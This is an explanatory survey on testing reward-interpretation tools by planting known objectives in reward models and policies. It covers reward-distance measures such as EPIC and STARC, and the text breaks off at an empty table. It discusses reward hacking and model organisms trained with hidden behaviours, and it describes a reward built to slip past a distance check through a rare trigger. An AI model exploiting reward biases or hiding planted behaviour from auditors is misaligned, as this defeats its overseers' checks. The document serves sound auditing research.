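# Planting known reward functions to test whether reward interpretation methods recover them

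## Reward models and the idea of planting a known answer

Interpretability research develops methods for finding out what a trained neural network computes. These methods can mislead, so researchers test them on networks where they know the answer in advance. They build an objective, such as a reward function, a rule or a bias, into a model, then run the method and compare its output with the planted objective. The test works both on reward models, which score an AI system's behaviour during training, and on the AI systems themselves.

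### Reward functions, policies and reward models

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to a situation, an action or a response, with higher numbers meaning better. In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called the policy. It acts, receives a reward, and is adjusted to get more reward. A programmer can write the reward function for a simple game in a few lines of code, but most of what people want from an AI system is harder to write down. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that a hand-written objective can ignore things users care about, or contain quirks that a policy exploits. Developers therefore often train a neural network, called a reward model, to supply the number.

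With language models, the policy generates a response y to a prompt x, and the reward model takes both and returns a single score, r(x, y). Developers usually build the reward model by attaching a small linear layer to a language model, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and the linear layer converts the last list into the score.

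The training data are comparisons. Someone looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. The Bradley-Terry model of preference assumes that every response i has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and beats response j with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into a statement about scores:

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

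Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as it can, which comes to minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the probability σ(1.5) is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would drop to 0.18 and the loss would rise to 1.70, so training changes the model much more on pairs that it ranks wrongly. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores. This is one reason it takes some theory to say when two reward functions are the same.

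Training then adjusts the policy to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score by exploiting something the reward model rewards but people do not value. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a period of training in which the part of the score due to bias rises while true quality stays flat or falls.

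### The tools under test

Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools read its activations or weights.

A saliency map shows which parts of an input the reward is most sensitive to. Michaud and colleagues made these maps either by computing the gradient of the reward with respect to each pixel, or by blurring one region of an image at a time and recording how much the predicted reward changed (an occlusion map). They used the maps to form hypotheses, which they then tested with inputs built by hand.

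That second step leads to counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that differ in only one feature, so any change in reward is due to that feature. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the comparison in both directions. It adds a suspected feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and counts the explanation as well supported only if the first score rises and the second falls. Such pairs are hard to make with text because it is difficult, for example, to add a list to an answer without changing anything else.

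A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a property of the input from another model's activations. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), linear probes detected length, uncertainty and position biases inside reward models, in the best cases with perfect separation. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the reward model's score depends on it.

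Sparse autoencoders make no prior guess about which property to look for. They approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary,

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j z_j \mathbf{d}_j \quad \text{with most } z_j = 0,$$

in the hope that each direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ stands for one concept. A person or another model then has to work out what each entry means, typically by reading the texts that activate it.

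The logit lens applies a language model's final step to activations from a middle layer, which shows which words score highest at that point. A reward model doesn't output word scores, so *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses the weights of the final reward layer instead. This gives a provisional reward at every depth of the network.

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs and watching how the output changes. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) derives the vector from contrasting examples, such as honest and dishonest responses. Another common choice is the average difference between a planted model's activations and those of the model it came from.

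An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) use the example of a model trained to hint at the secret word "tree" without writing it. They collect the model's activations on a prompt, insert them at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, and ask the oracle for the word. Although the oracle's answers are easy to read, they are hard to trust. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists false statements and vagueness as known faults, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

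These tools can also contradict one another. Nadaf measured how much each component of two working reward models appeared to contribute to the score, and found that this did not predict the effect of swapping the component's activations for those from another response. With an ordinary reward model, there is no known answer to show which result to believe.

### From planted objective to score

Planting supplies the key, but several steps lie between the objective that researchers choose and the verdict on a tool:

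planted objective → training data → learned reward → interpretation → score

For example, researchers might plant an objective R that rewards bulleted lists as well as correct answers. This flaw is realistic, since *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that lists, links, bold text and emojis shift reward models' preferences. R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus 0.5 if the response contains a list. The researchers collect pairs of responses, label the one with the higher R as preferred, and train a reward model on the pairs. The function this model computes is the learned reward. The researchers then apply an interpretation tool to it and get "this model rewards correct answers". The scoring rule counts this interpretation as a failure because it doesn't mention lists.

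The reward model may never have learned the planted bonus for lists. It can rank a correct answer above a wrong one on correctness alone, so many of the training pairs teach it nothing about lists. The bonus decides the label only when both responses are equally correct and just one has a list. If such pairs are rare, the model may learn to reward only correctness, and a tool that finds no list bonus would then be marked wrong even though it described the learned reward accurately. Researchers can check for this before running any tool by comparing the model's scores for the same answers with and without bullets.

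Planting a known reward sometimes fails. Wang and colleagues trained policies on scores that included a known bonus in eight settings, and in two of them the policy never learned the behaviour that the bonus rewarded. They suspect that the behaviour was too rare in those settings for the policy to discover it. Michaud and colleagues found a subtler failure in reward models. They trained networks directly on the output of reward code, without noisy human labels, yet some networks matched the code in the training situations by following a different rule.

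If the score goes up when someone adds bullets, the bonus is in the network and the tool missed it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) isolated this kind of failure by removing the trained network. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 feature directions they had chosen, so they knew the features were there. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Activation oracles raise the same issue, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates the information that activations contain from an oracle's ability to put it into the intended answer.

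The remaining possible cause is the scoring rule. If the tool had returned "prefers answers broken into itemised points", a search for the word "bulleted" would have marked a good answer wrong. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models with secret words to test a tool that turns activations into free text. Their scoring rule was strict but unambiguous: it counted only whole-word matches, so "dancer" got no credit when the secret word was "dance".

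Rules for judging success can also be too generous. The autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which would look like success to anyone without the list of true features. Sheshadri and colleagues let an AI investigator submit ten guesses about a planted behaviour and count a success if any is right, so lucky guesses can raise the success rate as well as good tools.

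A rule can even require something impossible. In the list example, any bonus between 0 and 1 puts the four kinds of response in the same order and produces identical labels, so no tool could recover the figure 0.5 from what the network learned. Noisy labels that followed Bradley-Terry probabilities would help, because a list would then win an otherwise equal comparison about 62% of the time, and the size of the bonus could be calculated from that rate.

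### Where researchers plant the objective

Where the objective is planted determines which steps of the chain need checking. When it is planted in reward code, as in the simple games that Michaud and colleagues used, the objective is a short, readable program, and the uncertainty is about what the network learned from the program's outputs.

A researcher can also plant a reward less directly, by editing the preference data used to train a reward model. This gives exact control over the data but only indirect control over the learned reward. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) describes four ways to work an objective into an existing set of comparisons: flipping the labels, rewriting the responses in place, bringing in outside examples, or generating new pairs. The paper uses the altered data to train policies directly, without a separate reward model, but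 the same edits would also work for training one.

It is also possible to leave the reward model alone and alter the scores that it gives out. Wang and colleagues do this with one line of arithmetic,

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha \cdot b,$$

where the first term on the right is the score from an ordinary judge model, and b is 1 if a second judge detects the chosen feature (self-praise, say) and 0 otherwise. In their main experiments α is 0.5. No network has to learn the bias for it to enter the reward, and because the two parts stay separate in the records, the researchers can watch them come apart during training. What remains open is whether the policy finds the bonus.

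The last option is to plant the objective in the weights of a policy. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of one language model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, using either conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or documents that describe it. These models are called model organisms, after the laboratory animals. They have no reward score to interpret, so the tool has to find a behaviour or a rule. The difficulty depends partly on how the researchers planted it.

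### Why the test needs a model with nothing planted

Even if the tool passes by naming lists for the planted model, the result could be an accident. The tool may name lists for any model, or the network may have favoured lists before the planting, as many reward models do. An unplanted control tests for both possibilities. In the list example, the researchers would train a second reward model in the same way on the same pairs, but with labels for correctness alone, and run the same tool on it. If the tool named lists for 80% of planted models and 40% of unplanted ones, a report of lists would only double the odds that someone had planted them.

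Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran a similar control, checking how often their tool named each secret word on models that concealed a different one. This was rare for most words, but "book" turned up in 40% of the readings from models with other secrets, for at least one of the language models they tested. The tool's high success rate on the "book" model is therefore very weak evidence that it detected the secret. Szablewski and colleagues estimate a similar noise floor by scoring the tools' output on each family of models against the behaviours planted in the other families.

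An audit outside reward modelling shows how badly a test can go wrong without such a check. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) studied methods for detecting whether a language model treats a combination of identities differently from what the separate identities would predict. A common criterion flags a combination that is further from the average than either identity alone. But if one identity shifts a model's answers by 3 points on one scale and another shifts them by 4 points on a second scale, a person with both is 5 points from the average even if the model gives the combination no special treatment. On 150 artificial datasets with no interaction between identities, the criterion with its usual statistical test flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 subgroups and raised at least one false alarm in every dataset.

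The researchers then planted interactions of known size. The old criterion detected only 32% of them, even with a corrected statistical test. Their replacement, which measures distance from the sum of the separate effects, detected 84%. It had averaged 0.09 false flags per dataset when there were no interactions.

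## When a recovered reward counts as the planted one

A control with no planted objective shows how often a tool reports an objective that nobody planted. Researchers also need a rule for deciding when a report matches an objective they did plant. Requiring an exact match would be too strict. If the planted reward is R and a tool returns 2R + 3, its values are generally wrong, but both functions rank all responses in the same order. The theory of reward learning describes which mismatches are harmless for which purposes.

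### Different rewards behind the same data

At each step of a multi-step task, a policy takes an action a in a state s and arrives in a new state s′. A reward function gives a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

Even unlimited data about such a task can fit more than one reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function into observations, such as people's choices between runs. It groups reward functions for which f gives the same observations, and calls this division the invariance partition of f. A learning method can return any reward function in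 the group that contains the true one, even with more data of the same kind.

The same idea describes what a user needs. Let g turn a reward function into whatever the user wants from it, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient for that use if, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$,

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\ \Rightarrow\ g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

In other words, any two rewards that the data can't separate must give the same result in use.

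Multiplying a reward by a positive constant is the simplest change that leaves the best policy alone. Potential shaping is a less obvious one. It gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential shaping adds a state's discounted potential to the reward when the policy enters that state and subtracts its potential when the policy leaves. For example, suppose a corridor has a start, a middle and a goal, the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the middle has a potential of 5 and the other two states have 0, the step from the start to the middle earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the step from the middle to the goal earns 1 − 5 = −4. The discounted return for the whole run is still 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9. Walking to the middle and back earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so the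 policy gains nothing by repeating that loop. But anyone who read the new rewards one at a time would conclude that reaching the middle is good and reaching the goal is bad, which is why some researchers remove shaping before they try to interpret a learned reward.

S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose pressing a button leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and 0 for the rooms have the same average as rewards of 5 and 5, so replacing one pair with the other doesn't change any policy's expected return. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value because they don't affect the average.

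Skalse and Abate (2024) state in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. These are therefore the only harmless differences between a recovered reward and the planted one.

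In single-turn language tasks, the prompt is the starting state and the response ends the run, so potential shaping can only add a constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding any function f(x) of the prompt to a reward r(x, y) changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the best policy under a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and f(x) cancels in that difference.

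### Which differences matter for which use

| Change to the reward | Best policy, same environment | Best policy after the environment changes | Training with a fixed drift penalty | Reading one score on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Same | Same | Can differ | Misleading |
| Potential shaping | Same | Same | Same | Misleading |
| S′-redistribution | Same | Can differ | Same | Misleading |
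| A constant for each prompt | Same | Does not arise | Same | Misleading |

The scale of a reward matters when training includes a fixed penalty, because doubling the reward halves the penalty's relative weight. A tool that recovers a reward only up to scale therefore can't predict how much training will change a language model.

S′-redistribution is risky in a new environment because it can change which action is best. Suppose a second button always gives a reward of 6. When the first button is equally likely to lead to either room, it is worth 5 under both versions of the reward, so a policy should press the second button. If the first button now leads to the first room 90% of the time, it is worth 9 under the version with rewards of 10 and 0, but still 5 under the 5-and-5 version, so the best button depends on the version. Skalse and colleagues prove that, starting from any true reward,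 S′-redistribution can produce another reward with any expected values for the actions whose results have changed. A method that recovers a reward only up to S′-redistribution therefore guarantees almost nothing about those actions.

The form of the data also affects what can be recovered. The same paper generalizes the list bonus example by proving that noisy comparisons can reveal the sizes of rewards, at least when the noise follows Bradley-Terry probabilities. Perfect comparisons reveal only the order of rewards, which isn't always enough even to find the best policy. If outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, the order doesn't show whether getting B for certain is better than a coin toss between A and C.

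*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward which keeps only the true ranking of responses is enough for training to improve on the starting policy, so recovering the order can still be useful. But this guarantee is much weaker than finding the best policy, and a tool could recover the right ranking while getting the size of every reward wrong.

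To recover the size of a reward from noisy choices, researchers also need to know how noisy the choices are. A 62% win rate for lists fits a bonus of 0.5 with standard Bradley-Terry noise, but also fits a bonus of 1 from judges who are twice as noisy. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that learn the noise along with the reward. Comparisons alone don't determine both, but researchers can determine both by adding judgments of individual responses against two different thresholds.

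What people are assumed to be comparing also matters. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers people who compare short segments of behaviour by the total reward in each. Even exhaustive comparisons of this kind can fail to identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one, for example when every segment is a single step. If people instead compare how far each segment falls short of the best available behaviour, exhaustive comparisons do identify such a reward. Inferring a reward from behaviour is at least as sensitive to assumptions. Skalse and Abate find that a very mild error in the assumed link between goals and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

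### What a set of comparisons plants

These results also bear on the planting itself, because researchers can misjudge which reward their data contain. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, study the case where one process produces the preferred responses and another independently produces the rejected ones. Bradley-Terry training then has an exact target:

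$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the "good" and the "bad" process produce response y.

Suppose a researcher wants to plant a preference for correct answers with a small bonus for lists, and writes two prompts for a language model. With the good prompt, the model answers correctly 90% of the time and uses lists 80% of the time. With the bad prompt, it answers correctly 60% of the time and uses lists 20% of the time. If the two features are independent under each prompt, correctness adds log(0.9/0.6) − log(0.1/0.4), or about 1.8, to the reward, and a list adds log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8), or about 2.8. The researcher has planted a reward that gives more weight to lists than to correctness. A tool that reported this accurately would fail a test based on the researcher's description of the reward.

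Some preference data fit no reward function. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then approaches the closest fit a Bradley-Terry model allows, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. In such cases, the planted objective can be specified only as precisely as the mixture of pairs in the data.

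Score differences also have a clear meaning only between responses that the comparisons connect. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of data that compare items only within one domain, such as poems. A model trained on poems compared with poems and code compared with code will still score a poem higher or lower than a program, but the data don't determine that difference, so failing to recover it shouldn't count against a tool.

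### The EPIC distance

Once researchers know which differences to ignore, they can measure the rest. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distance measures when the true reward is available, as it is when researchers plant it. The best-known measure is the two-step Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020).

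The first step removes potential shaping by converting each reward to a canonical form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the draws. Suppose shaping has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R. The first term in the brackets is γ times the average reward for leaving s′, which contains −Φ(s′), so it cancels the γΦ(s′). The second term subtracts the average reward for leaving s, which cancels the −Φ(s). The last term cancels the remaining constants. All shaped versions of a reward therefore have the same canonical form.

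The second step samples many transitions and calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The distance is

$$D = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance either.

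### Four responses

The planted reward in the earlier example gives 1 for a correct answer plus 0.5 for a list. A reward model might learn these weights swapped, giving 0.5 for a correct answer and 1 for a list.

| Response | Planted reward R | Learned reward | 2R + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no list | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong, list | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Correct, no list | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Correct, list | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

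All four responses answer the same prompt, so shaping can only add a constant, which doesn't affect the correlation. The planted and learned rewards both average 0.75. The products of their deviations from that average add up to 1, and the squared deviations of each add up to 1.25, so the correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The distance is √0.2/√2, or about 0.32. The correlation between R and 2R + 3 is 1, so the distance between them is 0.

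The learned reward's correlation of 0.8 looks like a fairly good recovery, and it ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly. In the sixth, it ranks a wrong answer with a list above a correct answer without one. This is the only pair in which the two features conflict.

Training a policy might not expose the error. Both rewards give their highest score to a correct answer with a list, so a policy that can always produce one behaves the same under either. Gleave and colleagues give an equivalent case: a user likes A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward scores A highest, then C, then B. The agent goes to A and appears to have the right goal, but if A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite option.

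The distance also depends on which responses the researcher samples, even when both rewards stay the same. If 45% of the responses are correct and contain a list, 45% are wrong and contain no list, and the other two combinations make up 5% each, the correlation rises to about 0.98 and the distance falls to 0.11.

Using several prompts can also distort the distance unless each prompt's average score is subtracted first. Suppose a second prompt has the same four kinds of response, and a reward model learns the planted reward perfectly except that it adds 10 to every score on that prompt. The addition doesn't change any comparison within a prompt, but pooling all eight scores gives a distance of 0.67, close to the value for unrelated rewards. Pooling can also make opposite rewards look similar. If two rewards have exactly opposite preferences and both add 10 on the second prompt, their distance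 is only 0.11. Gleave and colleagues found the same fault in a simpler measure that correlates the total returns of runs, which fails when the runs start in different states.

### What a small distance guarantees

EPIC comes with a bound on regret, which is the return that a user loses by optimising the wrong reward. If $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and G is the return measured by $R_A$, then

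$$G(\pi_A^*) - G(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

The norm $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the rewards. K depends on how well the sampled transitions cover those that the two best policies visit, and it is large when coverage is poor.

The bound guarantees that the loss approaches 0 as the distance does, but it is very loose. In a 3 × 3 grid with five actions and uniform sampling, K can be as high as 9 × 9 × 5 = 405. If γ is 0.99 and every reward is 1 or −1, the right-hand side is then 648,000 times the distance, while no policy can lose more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance is below about 0.0003.

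In practice the distance was more informative than that. Gleave and colleagues trained reward models on data from a known true reward, in a maze where the agent has to get round a wall. They measured each model's distance from the true reward on transitions sampled from random behaviour. The models trained on reward labels and on preferences had distances of 0.04 and 0.07. New policies trained on them earned average returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 earned by a policy trained on the true reward. Two models trained on demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies earned −27 and −31. The ranking largely held in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

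The EPIC distance can also detect differences between rewards that don't show in a trained policy's behavior. The paper compares two rewards in a small grid with a cliff. If every move succeeds, both rewards lead to the same best path beside the cliff. If the agent sometimes slips, only one of them makes a safer detour worthwhile. Their EPIC distance is 0.27, although they would seem equivalent judging only by policies in the version without slipping.

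The most relevant test for planted objectives is "Mirage", a reward that the researchers designed to defeat the measure. It copies the true reward everywhere except near a false goal on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot, so Mirage had a distance of 0.017, smaller than that of either good reward model. A policy trained on it nevertheless scored −30. When the researchers mixed random and expert behaviour, the sample included the false goal and the distance rose to 0.40. Any black-box comparison can likewise miss a planted flaw with a rare trigger if the test inputs never set it off.

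### Objections to EPIC

EPIC's canonical form draws s and s′ independently, so it includes transitions that can't happen. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out that a learned reward hasn't been trained on these transitions. Their example is a home robot that teleports across a room, for which the reward model's output will probably be arbitrary. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could follow. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC.

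Gleave and colleagues included impossible transitions on purpose, because these may become possible in a different environment. But the objection is strong when the goal is to judge an interpretation tool. If the planted and learned rewards differ only on events that never occur, a large distance between them shows little about whether the network learned the planted objective.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) challenges the guarantee by proving that EPIC is neither sound nor complete. In its terms, a distance is sound if a small value ensures low regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, and complete if a large value ensures that some choice of policies produces high regret.

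Suppose two rewards share large, varied values on impossible transitions, but their values on possible transitions rank policies in opposite orders. The impossible transitions dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to 0 even though each reward's best policy is the other's worst. EPIC's regret bound still holds because it grows with the size of the rewards, including their values on impossible transitions, and so permits a loss much larger than the gap between the best and worst policies. Conversely, two rewards that agree on every possible transition and differ on every impossible one rank all policies identically but have a distance above 0.

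STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, a family of measures that remove S′-redistribution as well as shaping. One version uses the canonical form

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where S′ is drawn from the real environment and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy π. The method then rescales both canonical rewards to a standard size and measures how far apart they are. The distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and the paper proves that every STARC measure is sound and complete. It also shows that DARD is not complete.

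The STARC measure above predicted regret moderately better than EPIC and DARD did. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, its correlation with regret was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. The distance was harder to estimate in a larger environment. In a simulated robot-arm task, the researchers compared the true reward with a shaped copy of itself. The correct distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, with a random reward at 1.38 and the true reward with its sign reversed at 1.71. But a rule that counted a reward as recovered only if its distance was below 0.5 would have rejected the shaped copy, even though it is a perfect recovery.

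*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) examines what happens when researchers have sampled few of the possible transitions, as is normal. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of start and end states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can experience fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's sample formula divides the total observed reward by the number of transitions that full coverage would provide, so missing transitions distort the averages that should cancel the shaping.

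The researchers measured the distortion by randomly shaping a constant reward of 1 1,000 times and calculating the canonical value of one transition each time. The standard deviation of that value was 0 with full coverage, 2.84 with about 33% of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing. Their own measure, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds terms to the canonical form so that the averages follow the transitions that were actually observed. It was more reliable than EPIC and DARD on sparse data, although it takes more computation than EPIC. They also object that calculating STARC's value functions can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which distance measures were meant to avoid.

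EPIC is still in use. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced the EPIC distance between vision-language reward models and the true reward in every environment tested. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which studied methods that repeatedly revise a reward function, found that the EPIC distance between each method's best reward and a reference reward was almost uncorrelated with the resulting performance. The rank correlations were −0.08 and +0.08 on two sets of robot-control tasks.

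That result shows that a reward's usefulness for training is poor evidence that it matches a particular planted reward. It doesn't show that EPIC failed to measure similarity, because very different rewards can train equally good policies and EPIC sets no lower limit on regret. The study also sampled transitions from competent policies, the kind of narrow sample that hid Mirage.

Most of the disagreement about impossible transitions doesn't apply to single-turn reward models, because they have no next state. Researchers still have to subtract a constant for each prompt and choose which responses to compare. The four-response example shows how much the choice of responses affects the result.

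### Planted, learned and intended rewards

In the four-response example, the researchers who planted the list bonus presumably wanted a model that rewards correctness alone. That gives three rewards to compare:

- **Intended:** 1 for a correct answer.
- **Planted:** 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for a list.
- **Learned:** 0.5 for a correct answer and 1 for a list.

The distance from the intended reward to the planted one is 0.23, from planted to learned 0.32, and from intended to learned 0.53. A tool that reports "mainly lists, and correctness to a lesser extent" describes the learned reward accurately, even though its report reverses the order of the planted weights. It has also found the kind of problem that reward interpretation is supposed to find.

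A tool that reports "correct answers" describes the intended reward, but its output might rest on assumptions about what a developer would want rather than on any information from the network. Planting an unintended bonus exposes this problem, because a tool that always describes sensible goals will miss the bonus.

The distance between the planted and learned rewards also shows how well a reward model has learned what was planted, and so how fair it is to grade interpretation methods against the planted reward. A policy doesn't output reward scores that can be correlated with the planted reward, so researchers have to rely on how often it shows the planted behaviour.

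### Other scoring rules

Distances can be computed only when the planted and recovered rewards are both numerical functions. Many tools instead describe the reward in words, and researchers then often ask a person or a language model whether the description matches the planted objective. "This model rewards correct answers and lists" would probably pass, even though the weights in the example are reversed, because it is true of both the planted and the learned reward. A judge could catch the error by requiring the description to say which answer gets the higher reward when the two features conflict.

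Prediction is a stricter test. Someone uses the tool's output to predict the model's scores or choices on new inputs, and the result is the share of correct predictions. This avoids arguments about wording, but a wrong interpretation can still do well if the inputs are poorly chosen. If correctness and lists favor different responses in only 2% of the test pairs, an interpretation that reverses their weights will still be right 98% of the time. If every response with a list is also longer than the alternatives, "rewards length" will predict as well as "rewards lists".

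The same weakness affects tests of reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy on test pairs correlated with how well policies performed after optimising the reward, but the correlation could weaken when the test prompts differed from those used later. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes a more serious possibility, in which two rewards lead to identical outputs in training but very different behaviour once the inputs change. A prediction test needs inputs that distinguish between the plausible explanations, and planting makes these inputs easier to choose because researchers know which explanations they need to distinguish.

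Under a third rule, the tool must name the features that cause the reward. Ordinary preference data can't provide an answer key because, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes, a label records which response won but not which of its qualities decided the choice. Planting provides an answer key, at least for the planted reward. The learned reward may still depend on a stand-in such as length, so researchers have to use counterfactual pairs to check that changing the named feature changes the score. If they checked only the names, "correctness and lists" would also get full marks whichever feature had the larger weight. Measuring the size of each effect would reveal the error, since adding a list raises the learned reward by 1 and correcting the answer raises it by only 0.5.

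Because many rewards can fit the same evidence, a tool could reasonably return a range of candidates. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) does this for language models by comparing a trained model's outputs with those of a baseline model and calculating a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain the difference. A test of such a tool needs to check how much probability it gives to the planted reward and how widely it spreads the rest, because a distribution wide enough to include every reward will always include the planted one.

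## Controlled experiments with rewards written in code

Researchers first checked reward interpretations against a known answer in simple games, where a few lines of code define the reward. They can use the code to label as many examples as they need to train a network, then compare the trained network with the code.

This design began as a way to avoid collecting human comparisons, which is slow. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained policies to play nine Atari games from comparisons of short clips, without access to the games' scores. In most runs, a program compared two clips of about 1.7 seconds, choosing the one with more game reward. It produced labels quickly, up to 6,800 in a run, and the researchers could check the learned reward against the game reward used to produce the labels.

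The planted reward can leak into the input. Atari screens display the score, so a network could predict the reward by detecting a change in the digits, without learning anything about the game. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) covered the score with a black patch in all seven games, along with the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro. A later study left the score on the screen and showed that the worry was justified.

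### A network that learned a different rule

In that study, Michaud and colleagues trained their networks directly on the output of the reward code, using transitions from an expert policy. Any mismatch therefore had to come from what the networks learned.

The first game, CoinFlipGoal, takes place on an 11 × 11 greyscale grid. A goal block appears in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for covering it and 0 otherwise. The network receives images from before and after the move, s and s′. Computing the coded reward requires both, because the agent hides the goal by standing on it and only s shows where the goal was. But the saliency maps showed that the network's output was much more sensitive to s′ than to s.

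The researchers guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule, which outputs 0 if a goal is visible in s′ and 1 otherwise. This rule is always right in training because a goal can disappear only when the agent covers it. They then built transitions by hand on which this rule and the true reward disagree.

| Handmade transition | Reward code | Network |
|---|---|---|
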